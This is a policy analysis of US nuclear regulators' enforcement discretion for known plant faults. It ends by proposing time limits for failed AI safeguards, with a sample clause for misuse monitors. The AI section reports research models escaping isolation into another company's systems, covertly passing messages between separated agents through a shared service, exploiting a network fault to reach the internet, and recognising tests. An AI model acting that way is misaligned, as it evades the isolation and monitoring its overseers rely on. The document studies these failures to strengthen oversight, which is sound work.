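Auditors and outside critics have reviewed how the NRC treats known faults across many plants. One review, in 1994, dealt directly with NOEDs. Most of the others cover faults that licensees left in place for years without a comparable deadline, so they help show how much the deadline in a NOED matters.

### The 1994 review of NOEDs

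NOEDs replaced what the NRC called "temporary waivers of compliance". In May 1994 the agency found that its staff were applying the NOED policy inconsistently. It set up a team to review the policy and its use, and its Inspector General, who acts as internal auditor, made a separate assessment. According to the NRC's *Issue 180*, the reviewers found that staff had generally followed their procedures and had sound technical reasons for their decisions. The NRC kept the policy and issued clearer guidance on 2 November 1995.

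The findings are only partly independent. The NRC (1995) told licensees that the Inspector General looked at nontechnical aspects, which left the NRC's own team to judge the technical ones. Neither account describes the inconsistencies or gives the number of notices affected.

Much of the 1995 guidance survives in Appendix F, but the earlier version allowed more time. A regional office could grant up to 14 days, or longer in unusual circumstances, whereas the main threshold for extra justification is now five days. Headquarters issued a separate kind of NOED to cover the time needed to amend a licence. This supports the inference that the notice-number series that ended in 2004 belonged to headquarters.

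Under the guidance, staff also had to look closely at avoidable requests, such as those caused by a missed test, an unstocked spare part or a misread specification. Staff could refuse a request that the licensee could have avoided by adopting improved specifications already available. Wolf Creek had put off applying for a better time limit before its 2020 request, but the NRC still granted the request.

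### David Lochbaum's argument

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists. In April 2013 he argued against NRC leniency in a handout, which the Pennsylvania group EFMR posted as *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*.

Before the NRC imposes or changes a requirement, it carries out a formal analysis and quantifies the costs and benefits as far as it can. Lochbaum argued that it does no such analysis before accepting a plant's violation of an existing requirement, except through the NOED process. When a single reactor is about to violate one of its technical specifications, that process produces the "formal, highly-structured, reasoned analysis" that he found missing elsewhere. Lochbaum, a persistent critic of the NRC, therefore treated the NOED as the better-documented way to grant an exception. He objected to violations that continue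 for years without a comparable decision to allow them.

As part of his evidence, Lochbaum excerpted a May 1997 report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined three plants with long histories of uncorrected faults: Salem in New Jersey, Millstone and Cooper. The NRC required Salem's licensee to fix 43 deficiencies before restarting its reactors, and all but five had existed while a reactor was running. Two had persisted for six or seven years. GAO concluded that the NRC had tolerated such problems because it trusted the redundancy in the plants' designs and the licensees' promises to make repairs.

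GAO picked these plants because members of Congress were already worried about poor performers, so the plants do not represent the industry. The same report described the industry's overall safety performance as good and improving. But the report does show that a licensee could keep running a reactor with known faults for years without asking for a NOED, because many faults do not breach a technical specification and so never start a completion time.

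### Fire protection: interim measures that lasted for years

Lochbaum's main example was fire. The NRC attributes about half the core damage risk at operating reactors to accidents that begin with one.

In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. In 1980 the NRC required plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment, for example with a barrier that can withstand a three-hour fire. Many plants, built to different designs and at different times, had difficulty complying.

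GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) describes how they managed. The NRC had granted about 900 exemptions since 1981. Many plants also relied on "operator manual actions", such as sending someone to turn a valve by hand if fire disables its controls. One site had 584 approved manual actions. When a barrier was defective, licensees could use interim compensatory measures without asking the NRC first. These were usually fire watches, in which staff patrol an area or stay in it until the repair is done.

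The operator of one reactor had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in fire barriers. Officials at several other plants told GAO that they typically used fire watches whenever a fire protection feature was deficient, and GAO found that some measures had lasted for years. GAO visited 10 of the country's 65 sites and warned that they were not a representative sample, so the five-year case does not show what was typical. The NRC could not say what was typical either, because it had no central database of long-running measures.

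There is no time limit because, as the NRC pointed out in its 1995 guidance, technical specifications state when a reactor must shut down but regulations generally do not. A licensee that breaches the fire regulations must correct the fault promptly, but neither this requirement nor the NRC's 1997 guidance set a number of days. The 1997 guidance allowed enforcement if the licensee missed the first available opportunity to correct the fault without a good reason.

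GAO recommended that the NRC define how long an interim measure could last, identify the measures that exceeded that time and set deadlines for ending them. The NRC (2008) replied that it would prepare a plan, which might include a count of open fire-protection deficiencies with compensatory actions. Four years later, GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found progress on several fire issues, but the NRC had not implemented the recommendation on extended interim measures.

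By then many plants were moving to NFPA 805, a fire standard that the NRC has let licensees adopt since 2004. Under this standard, licensees use risk analysis to decide what needs protection. The NRC granted them enforcement discretion during the transition. Price (2007), a congressman from North Carolina, asked in his letter requesting the GAO review whether the transition had led plants to rely too heavily on interim measures. NC WARN (2008), a campaign group in the state, charged that NRC staff had no authority to stop plants from changing their compliance schedules over time.

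In 2013, Lochbaum counted 47 reactors in transition that he said met neither the 1980 rule nor the 2004 one. NRC inspectors did not re-examine manual actions that the agency already believed were noncompliant, and the known violations did not affect those plants' performance ratings. Other plants received Green findings for lapses such as poor lighting where the fire brigade dresses. If he was right, a plant with a large, acknowledged fire problem could have a cleaner record than one with a small, newly discovered fault.

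His handout also contains good evidence that the NRC could refuse an extension. The NRC denied Duke Energy's request for two more years to comply with NFPA 805. It calculated that the risk was about four times the largest acceptable increase in CDF for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the limit for a high-risk plant. The denial weakens NC WARN's charge that schedules could slip at will, but it supports Lochbaum's main point, because the size of the risk became a reason to act only after a deadline forced someone to calculate it.

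The NRC responded that many of the interim measures covered problems with little effect on risk, which plants could resolve by adopting the new standard. It had classified all 125 fires that plants reported between 1995 and 2007 as having limited safety significance, and GAO found the records consistent with this. But the barriers are meant for rare, severe fires, so this record cannot show that five years of patrols protected a plant as well as a sound seal would have. Experts also told GAO that the small number of fires left risk models with little data.

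### Discretion by memorandum

The NRC can also decline to enforce a requirement at every affected plant at once by issuing an enforcement guidance memorandum (EGM) to its inspectors. Licensees do not have to request this individually.

One of these, EGM 15-002, covered tornado missiles, objects such as poles or planks that a tornado could hurl at a plant. Some licensees found that pipes, vents or other exposed parts lacked the protection their licences assumed. Unlike a breach of the fire regulations, this lack of protection started a completion time. NRC's *Enforcement Discretion for Tornado Missile Protection Nonconformance*, a proposed policy, covers cases where equipment is inoperable for this reason alone and the specifications would force a shutdown if the licensee could not fix the fault in time. Building a steel or concrete shield can take far longer than 72 hours.

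The NRC's memorandum of 10 June 2015 allowed three years of discretion at plants with a higher tornado risk and five years at the rest. A 2017 revision let licensees apply for extensions. Staff needed further guidance to apply the memorandum consistently, which the NRC issued in 2016 and again in *Enforcement Discretion for Tornado-Generated Missile Protection Noncompliance, Revision 1* (2017). In *Closeout of Low Safety Significant/Low Risk Concerns* (2019), Nieh, who then headed the reactor office and now chairs the agency, told regional staff how to resolve the remaining issues. By September 2025 the memorandum was no longer on the NRC's list of temporary guidance. The discretion ended, though some plants had more time than the original terms allowed.

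Under *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026), signed on 10 February 2026, the NRC does not cite licensees for failing to make five kinds of immediate report. These include reports of the automatic start of certain safety systems, the transport of a contaminated person to hospital, and a condition that could have prevented a system from performing its safety function, such as removing decay heat. The discretion covers both past and future violations. Inspectors need not document its use, and the NRC assigns no tracking number.

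Pham cited recent executive actions that told agencies to reduce burdens on energy producers. Pham also cited staff's conclusion, reached while drafting a new rule, that dropping some of these reports would save money without harming safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for the change in 2018. When the commissioners agreed to a rulemaking in 2021, they told staff to abandon it if it would unacceptably reduce the agency's awareness of what was happening at plants. The memorandum granted much of the expected relief before the rulemaking was finished.

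The memorandum was due to expire on 23 November 2026, or earlier if the new rule came out first. In February, 23 November was also the planned publication date for the final rule, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported on 11 September that the rule was still a proposal, with a 30-day comment period to come. The planned date for the final rule had moved to 31 March 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US think tank. Unless the NRC has extended the memorandum, the old reporting duties have been enforceable again since 23 November, and licensees must meet them for about four months before the final rule is due.

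EGM 2026-001 is about fuses. A fuse should cut off the current before a faulty cable overheats, but at the FitzPatrick and Peach Bottom plants some fuses were too large for their cables. A fire in one area could cause a short circuit that heated such a cable along its whole length and damaged shutdown cables in another. Tests and analysis showed that this could happen with fewer than 2 per cent of the affected cables at each site.

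*Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001* (Groom, 2026) gives every plant until 22 July 2027 to look for the fault, record it in its corrective action programme and put any necessary compensatory measures in place. Each reactor then has until the end of its second refuelling outage after that date to fix it. US reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so the discretion should last about two and a half to five years in all. If a licensee applies for an exemption or amendment before its time runs out, the discretion continues while the NRC reviews the application. The memorandum expires on 31 December 2035.

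The table compares these arrangements with a NOED.

| | NOED | Interim fire measures, as of 2008 | Tornado missiles (15-002) | Reporting (2025-002) | Fuses (2026-001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Licensee, each time | Nobody | Nobody, except for an extension | Nobody | Nobody, but the licensee must find and record the fault |
| Risk assessment | For that plant on that day | No standard assessment of long use | One for the whole class | General analysis for a draft rule | One pessimistic calculation for all plants |
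| Length | Usually hours or days | No limit; over five years at one reactor | Three or five years, extendable | About nine months | About two and a half to five years, or longer during a review |
| Record | Published request and NRC letter | No central database | Reports from individual plants | None required of inspectors | Tracking number and inspection report |
| At expiry | Meet the specification or shut down | No expiry | Completion times apply again | NRC can cite violations again | Normal enforcement |

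The memoranda differ from each other almost as much as they differ from a NOED. The fuse memorandum leaves a record for each plant that uses it, while the reporting memorandum leaves none and also reduces the information available to reconstruct what happened. A separate regulation still requires written reports of many of these events, but within 60 days instead of hours.

### Why the NRC grants discretion to a whole class

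The NRC's fullest defence is in the memorandum on fuses. Staff at FitzPatrick, Peach Bottom and the NRC spent several years working out how serious the fault was and whether the plants had to report it. Replacing all the suspect fuses and circuit breakers would have taken a fraction of the effort. If every plant did the same analysis, engineers would have less time for problems that matter more to safety. Groom adds that the fault dates from the original design and that routine tests were unlikely to reveal it.

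The one-year search period also gives licensees a reason to look for the fault, because they avoid a citation if they find it within the year. Faults they find later go through normal enforcement. Without this offer, a licensee that investigated an old design problem would mainly be exposing itself to citations.

To show that the delay is tolerable, NRC staff calculated an upper estimate of the added risk for any plant. They started with the frequency of control room fires, 4.9 × 10⁻³ per year, and assumed that such a fire burns out the whole room. They multiplied this frequency by a 0.26 chance that nobody puts the fire out in time, a 0.1 chance of core damage and a further factor of 0.46. This gives an added CDF of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year for a single fire scenario. The NRC considers immediate action, such as ordering a shutdown, at 1 × 10⁻³ per year, about 17 times this estimate. Groom expects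 the true figure at most plants to be substantially lower.

That threshold is much looser than the one for a NOED. At 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a plant would reach the NOED guide for added core damage probability (5 × 10⁻⁷) in about three days. Even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the plant would reach the guide in about ten months, well before the discretion ends. The NRC also refused Duke's request, which implied a smaller increase than the upper estimate for the fuses. The NRC's limits for permanent licence changes are 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year for a low-risk plant and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a high-risk one, so four and 40 times those limits both imply an increase of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

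Part of the difference is that the fuse calculation deliberately combines the worst features of different plants. The rest is that NRC staff applied different tests. For a NOED or an extension like Duke's, they ask whether the added risk is small. For the fuses, they asked whether it was large enough to require prompt action. Many faults would add a risk that is not small but not large enough to require prompt action.

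The NRC's reasonable reply is that the wrong fuses have been in place for decades and shutting down every affected reactor would be out of proportion to the fault. This justifies some delay, but it is a weaker justification for allowing five years for a repair that the agency itself describes as cheap. Some of the work may, however, have to wait for an outage, when crews can safely disconnect the circuits.

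This memorandum includes a calculation and states its assumptions, so Lochbaum's claim that the NRC accepts violations without formal analysis does not fit it. The claim fits the reporting memorandum better. The NRC stopped enforcing the existing rule before the public could comment on the proposed one, although staff had studied the proposed rule's costs and benefits.

### Do exceptions drift without a short, enforced end?

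The longest exceptions here have no end date, as the critics would expect. But comparing them with the short ones is not a fair test of the critics' view, because the NRC gives short limits to faults that crews can repair quickly. Wolf Creek's engineers could replace a fan in hours. According to NC WARN, Duke said it would have to "gut and re-cable" its Oconee plant to comply with the old fire rules, which could not have been done in three days whatever the deadline.

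The faulty seals are stronger evidence because replacing them is ordinary maintenance, which a plant that can staff a fire watch for more than five years can presumably arrange. The licensee could keep postponing the repair because there was no deadline for ending the patrols.

The NRC's temporary guidance shows a similar pattern outside reactor safety. In September 2025, the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Appendix A* listed seven temporary memoranda. The oldest, from April 2013, gives "interim" guidance on calibrating instruments for rubidium-82, a radioactive material used in heart scans. The NRC has since made its planned rule on rubidium-82 generators part of a larger one due in March 2027, nearly 14 years after the memorandum. Two others, from 2018 and 2020, came off the list in July 2026 because the NRC had added examples of the same violations to its permanent policy, which replaced the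 temporary approach. The agency may have been right to act as it did each time.

A written end date helps only if the NRC keeps to it. The NRC let some plants go beyond the original tornado deadlines but refused Duke. The reporting memorandum is a current test, because the rule meant to replace it is late and extending the memorandum would be easiest for both the agency and the industry.

A licensee that has not finished its repair when a NOED runs out loses the revenue from its reactor, whereas one with unfinished work when the discretion on fuses runs out faces normal enforcement. Peach Bottom had the same fault before the memorandum existed, and normal enforcement there resulted in one Green violation and no fine.

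## What AI developers' safety frameworks could borrow, and where the comparison fails

Like reactor licensees, AI developers rely on safeguards that can fail while a system is in use. One example is a misuse monitor, software that scans users' requests and a model's answers and blocks those that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers' safety frameworks focus on which safeguards a model needs before training or release, and contain much less about safeguards that fail afterwards.

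### What the frameworks allow now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can keep operating without a safeguard it has publicly described. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report describing its safeguards every three to six months. It then either keeps to that description or tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them, generally in the next Risk Report. The policy sets no time limit for a deviation, sets no default action if one goes on too long, and requires no outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on deployment.

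Anthropic also promises to try hard to stop ongoing changes from significantly increasing the risk, but it exempts temporary changes and does not say how long "temporary" can be. Reactor licences, by contrast, set limits in hours on how long safety equipment can be out of service.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a firmer rule for the start of deployment. The company commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. These provisions set no time limit for repairing a safeguard that fails later.

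OpenAI's rule about alarms is the closest equivalent to a completion time. In July 2026, one of the company's research models broke out of its isolated environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, describes new monitoring that pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. But the limit applies to unexplained alarms, not to broken monitors, and nobody outside OpenAI takes part in the decision.

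A second incident showed how slowly people can act on an alarm. On 20 September a research agent exploited a fault in the training environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the 30-minute expectation covered this alarm, the teams exceeded it by about two hours.

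OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, contains stricter rules, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before OpenAI moves the model from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system now stops the job automatically.

OpenAI can also stop research jobs through a central system called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the system itself goes down. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the software running the models checks each job's permission and rejects the next request from any job the monitors have marked for termination. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software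 rejects every request until the service returns. The completion time for this safeguard is therefore in effect zero. The rule covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, while the company's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

Less detail is available on Google DeepMind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind is among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's nine common elements also include conditions for halting development, but no deadline for repairing a failed safeguard. These elements are too general to show whether Google DeepMind allows exceptions of its own, or who would approve them.

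### Features that could transfer

Published work has already pointed AI developers towards the nuclear industry, but only in general terms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power, and recommends working on risk before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) borrows the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning training run continues.

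Giving a failed AI safeguard a completion time, and judging extensions roughly as the NRC judges a NOED, goes further than those works. It is an inference from the reactor evidence, as are the clause below and the replies to most of the objections. Eight features of the reactor system could carry over:

| Feature | Reactor practice | Nearest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| A named safeguard with a pass mark | A generator must reach minimum voltage and frequency within 10 seconds | Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first version |
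| A limit fixed beforehand | 72 hours for one generator | OpenAI's 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| A default action at expiry | Shutdown | OpenAI expects teams to pause |
| Compensatory measures | Protecting the equipment that still works | OpenAI's overlapping layers of protection |
| A decision by someone other than the asker | NRC managers | Company leaders decide at both Anthropic and OpenAI |
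| A cap on repeats | Weak since the NRC dropped the second completion time | None in Anthropic's policy |
| Publication | The request and the NRC's letter, written within days | Anthropic's next Risk Report, up to six months later |
| Later scrutiny of the cause | NRC inspection | Independent reports on OpenAI's July incident |

A clear pass mark prevents arguments about whether equipment is operable. A generator that misses its 10-second limit is inoperable, so the supervisor has little to decide. "At least as robust as the first version" is a sensible aim for a classifier, but two engineers could disagree about whether a damaged one still meets it.

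AI developers should limit repeated exceptions more strictly than reactor practice does. Alternating equipment failures can keep a reactor running with safety equipment out of service for longer than any single completion time allows, and no rule capped Wolf Creek's repeated notices of enforcement discretion (NOEDs).

Finding someone to rule on extensions is harder. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. Both bodies could also rule on extensions, but they are part of Anthropic's own governance. California's SB 813, a bill on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments that OpenAI supports, could help provide an outside decision-maker. But an assessor who visits once a year could not do the job. The NRC can answer a licensee within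 hours partly because one of its inspectors already works at the plant.

Scrutiny after the event may be the most valuable of the eight. At Millstone, most of the added risk came from the months before the NOED, and only an inspection established that. AI has the start of a precedent in METR and Redwood Research, which published their own reports on OpenAI's July incident. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI investigates a broken safeguard whether or not it caused harm, and discloses the failure where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, but the internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

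### A clause for a failed misuse monitor

The following clause applies the eight features to a model that the public can already use. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. While the model is open to the public, two misuse monitors must check every conversation. Different teams must build them from different training data. Every hour, each monitor must block at least 950 of 1,000 prohibited requests in a test.
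2. The clock starts when a monitor fails a test or an alarm sounds. The engineer on duty has 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. Otherwise the clock keeps running from the original time.
3. If one monitor fails, the developer must switch off advanced biology and hacking functions within one hour for everyone except vetted users. Staff must also start to review a sample of conversations. Within four hours, the developer must test the other monitor for the same fault. Within 24 hours, it must restore the failed monitor.
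4. If both monitors fail, the developer must withdraw the model within 15 minutes. No extension is available.
5. If the developer misses any deadline in item 3, it must withdraw the model within one hour. It may offer an older model whose monitors both work. The withdrawn model may return when both monitors have passed six hourly tests in a row.
6. The developer may ask for one extension of up to 12 hours on the repair, at least four hours before time runs out. It must show that it knows the likely cause, that the other monitor does not share the fault and that the repair will fit into the extra time. An outside reviewer decides. Silence counts as refusal.
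7. In any period of 30 days, the model may run for at most 36 hours with a failed monitor, whichever monitor it is. Extensions count towards this total.
8. Within five working days of a withdrawal or a decision on an extension, the developer must publish the times, the suspected cause and any decision. It may hold back details that would help an attacker until it has fixed the fault.
9. Within 30 days, people who do not run the monitors must establish when the fault began and whether the developer could have prevented it.
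10. The developer may not use these periods for planned work, and it may not change the clause while a monitor is out of service.

Several items correct weaknesses in the reactor rules. Item 2 prevents the person who would benefit from a delay from deciding when the clock starts. Reactor licensees may schedule planned overhauls within a completion time, but item 10 rules this out. AI developers have less need for such overhauls, because they can normally run a new monitor alongside the old one before switching over.

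### One failure, hour by hour

Suppose the main monitor passes its test at 8 a.m. on a Monday and fails the next one.

| Time | Hours since failure | Event | Position under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 0 | The main monitor blocks 710 of 1,000 requests; the second monitor blocks 962 | The 24 hours begin |
| 9.30 a.m. | 0.5 | The engineer cannot show that the alarm is false | The clock keeps running from 9 a.m. |
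| 10 a.m. | 1 | Staff switch off the riskiest functions and start reviewing conversations | First deadline met |
| Noon | 3 | Staff suspect the weekend's model update, which changed the layout of answers; the second monitor passes another test | Four-hour check met |
| 5 p.m. | 8 | Staff reverse the update, but the monitor blocks only 880 requests | Still failed |
| Tuesday, 3 a.m. | 18 | Staff start to retrain the monitor and expect to finish at 3 p.m. | Repair will be six hours late |
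| 4 a.m. | 19 | The developer asks for eight more hours | Request is in time |
| 7 a.m. | 22 | The reviewer refuses | Original deadline stands |
| 9 a.m. | 24 | The repair is unfinished | Withdrawal must begin |
| 10 a.m. | 25 | Users move to the older model | Withdrawal complete |
| 3 p.m. | 30 | The retrained monitor passes | Five more passes needed |
| 8 p.m. | 35 | Both monitors pass for the sixth time in a row | The model returns |

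The reviewer refused because the developer could not explain the fault. If the update was the whole cause, reversing it should have fixed the monitor, but it did not. The second monitor had passed its tests, but the unexplained fault might still affect it in ways the tests did not cover. NRC staff accepted that risk at Millstone, where the wrong bearing was still in the pump.

Because the reviewer refused, users went ten hours without the newest model. If the reviewer had agreed, the public would have used a model with a failed monitor for five more hours, and the repair would have been finished two hours before the new deadline. The reviewer could not know at 7 a.m. that the repair would work, and the developer had already made one wrong diagnosis. By Tuesday evening, someone could still call the withdrawal unnecessary in hindsight, as the nuclear industry says of many reactor shutdowns.

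The model ran for 25 hours with a failed monitor, which leaves 11 of the 36 hours for the rest of the 30 days. If the second monitor failed the following week, staff would have 11 hours to repair it instead of 24. Under a reactor-style rule without a cap, they would get the full 24 again.

### What counts as a safe state

Reactor time limits exist partly because shutting down is itself risky. A language model produces no decay heat, so it needs no cooling pumps after its developer stops it. OpenAI can therefore let Control Room halt when it fails.

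The main argument for long completion times at reactors, that shutting down can add to the danger, is weak for most AI models. Withdrawing a chatbot costs revenue and inconveniences users, but it seldom makes the original danger worse. This is a reason to set limits in hours instead of days, and to grant extensions less readily.

| Activity | Safest available state | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
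| Public deployment | Withdraw the model or fall back to an older one | Users lose a service they depend on; agents stop halfway through a task |
| Training | Stop the model's output and save the run | Anything the model has already done outside its environment |
| Stored weights | Isolate the storage and limit who can reach it | Theft, including theft that has already happened |

For deployment, the exceptions are for people whom an interruption would harm. An agent that stops while rewriting a company's database may leave it unusable, and security teams may be using the model to defend a network. OpenAI already gives vetted cyber defenders separate access through its Daybreak programme, so a developer could keep a small, closely watched service open for such users while it withdraws the public one. It would have to decide beforehand who qualifies, because it will be hard to tell during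 a withdrawal which customers are essential.

Training a model is easier to interrupt than running a reactor. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Both pauses delayed research but did not endanger anyone in the way a reactor trip can.

This advantage may shrink. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Halting every model would then also halt that defence, much as shutting down a reactor can depend on the system that has broken. Developers would need to decide which models keep running during a halt and who monitors them.

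Stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have no safe state short of deletion, because someone can steal them even when the model is not running. Spent fuel similarly needs guarding long after the reactor has stopped. If someone copies the weights, the developer cannot recover the copy by fixing its security.

Completion times for security face a serious objection because the theft of model weights cannot be undone. Core damage is also irreversible, which partly answers the objection, but engineers know when a core has melted, while a thief may leave no trace. Restoring a broken access control after six hours therefore does not establish that the weights are still secure. A clause for weight security should allow no ordinary operation while a control is broken. The developer would isolate the storage at once and could use the permitted hours only for repairs while the storage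 stays isolated. It would then search its records for signs of theft before reconnecting anything.

### Missing data and shared faults

Engineers can estimate how often a diesel generator fails because operators have started such machines many thousands of times. AI developers have no comparable record for their safeguards. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe risks in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

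Reactor regulators set time limits before they had the risk calculations, and an AI developer could begin the same way, with short limits in round numbers. Fixed limits are appropriate until the data improve, because without failure rates the developer cannot use the later methods to calculate its own risk-informed completion time (RICT) or show that an extension adds no more than a minimal risk.

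A rough calculation can still help compare situations. Suppose users make 200 prohibited requests a day, and each monitor blocks 95 per cent of them independently of the other. About one request gets past both monitors every two days. If the main monitor blocks only 71 per cent, as in the example, 58 requests a day get past it, and about three of those also get past the second monitor. If the second monitor shares the fault and misses the same requests, all 58 get through. The state of the second monitor therefore matters far more than a few hours' difference in the time limit, which is why the clause requires a check on it within four hours.

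A generator outage doesn't make a storm more likely, but attackers may increase their efforts when they hear that a monitor is down, so this calculation can underestimate risk in a way the reactor one does not. The 200 requests could become 2,000. Risk would then grow more than in proportion to the length of the outage, and publishing the failure too early would make it worse. Short limits help, as does the permission to hold back details until the repair is complete. The delay needs a fixed end date so that it doesn't become a reason never to publish.

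Redundancy is a more basic problem. A plant can run for three days with one generator out of service because the other can do the whole job. OpenAI describes four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring. One of these can't necessarily replace another. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. If monitoring fails at that stage, isolation is almost the only protection left.

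Layers can also fail together. In the July incident, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for managing software packages to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through that service. The models bypassed both separations through one shared component, much as a shared fault can disable two diesel generators.

OpenAI has since removed vulnerable shared services and, after the September incident, added blocks in two independent layers. Those changes suggest an answer to the objection. To get a completion time, a developer should have to show that an independent backup works. Where there is no such backup, losing the safeguard means losing the whole function, and the clause should allow only minutes. Many AI safeguards would fail this condition today, so the clause would initially apply to fewer of them than a developer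 might hope.

A pump may perform differently under test conditions, as Dominion argued about V.C. Summer, but an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes. An hourly test is therefore reasonable for a classifier or a network barrier, which engineers can probe with known inputs. It would be poor evidence that a model's own good behaviour was "operable", and no one should set a completion time for restoring that behaviour.

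### Rules without a licence, and models that keep changing

A reactor licensee that ignores a completion time violates its licence. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board can change the policy by publishing the new version on the day it takes effect. Under that procedure, a developer could lengthen a 24-hour limit shortly before it expired. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

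A clause can make this harder by freezing its own text during a failure, as item 10 does. The developer could still break its promise, but it would have to do so openly instead of through an edit. The promises also have some legal backing now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act, and the California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A time limit written into that framework would carry more weight than one in a blog post. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so the clause's weight would depend on which document held it. None of this gives an official the NRC's power to grant or refuse a request for 12 more hours.

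Competition puts pressure on any voluntary limit. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies could set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This concern is reasonable for a year-long pause but has little force against withdrawing one model for ten hours, because no rival gains a lasting lead in that time. Developers could accept short, automatic limits without settling the dispute over longer pauses.

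They have also accepted longer delays. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out principles for legislation and writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The evidence so far concerns willingness, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose each pause when the occasion arose. A company under greater financial strain might choose differently.

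Another problem is that reactor specifications rest on decades of experience with machines that change little, while an AI developer may update a model every few weeks. An update can break a monitor that worked the day before, as in the example. A time limit that suits one model may also be far too long for its successor, which could do more damage in the same 24 hours.

Tying the limit to a test instead of a particular design deals with part of this. The developer would rerun the test at every update, and a more capable model would get a shorter limit or a higher pass mark before release. A useful precedent in the reactor rules is LCO 3.0.4, which restricts starting up with equipment already broken. OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and public release could serve the same purpose if a failed safeguard kept the model at its current stage. The clause would also need to expire, perhaps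 when the next major model is released, so that nobody reuses its numbers without checking them.

### Whether a time limit turns a ban into a permission

Critics could object that this approach weakens safety. If a framework forbids running a model without a monitor, a clause that allows it for 24 hours permits what the developer had promised not to do. Staff may also come to treat the 24 hours as an entitlement. Reactor experience gives some support to this worry, because licensees plan maintenance to fit their completion times and tend to schedule longer jobs when the limits are longer.

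Whether a time limit would make a framework stricter depends on the rule it replaces. Anthropic's current policy lets a safeguard lapse for an unstated time as long as the company later reports any noteworthy lapse, so a 24-hour limit would be stricter. Under OpenAI's rules for research, a job that reaches the internet now stops automatically, and giving staff a day to decide what to do would weaken that protection. Developers should therefore add time limits where their rules set none or allow open-ended discretion, and keep immediate stops as they are.

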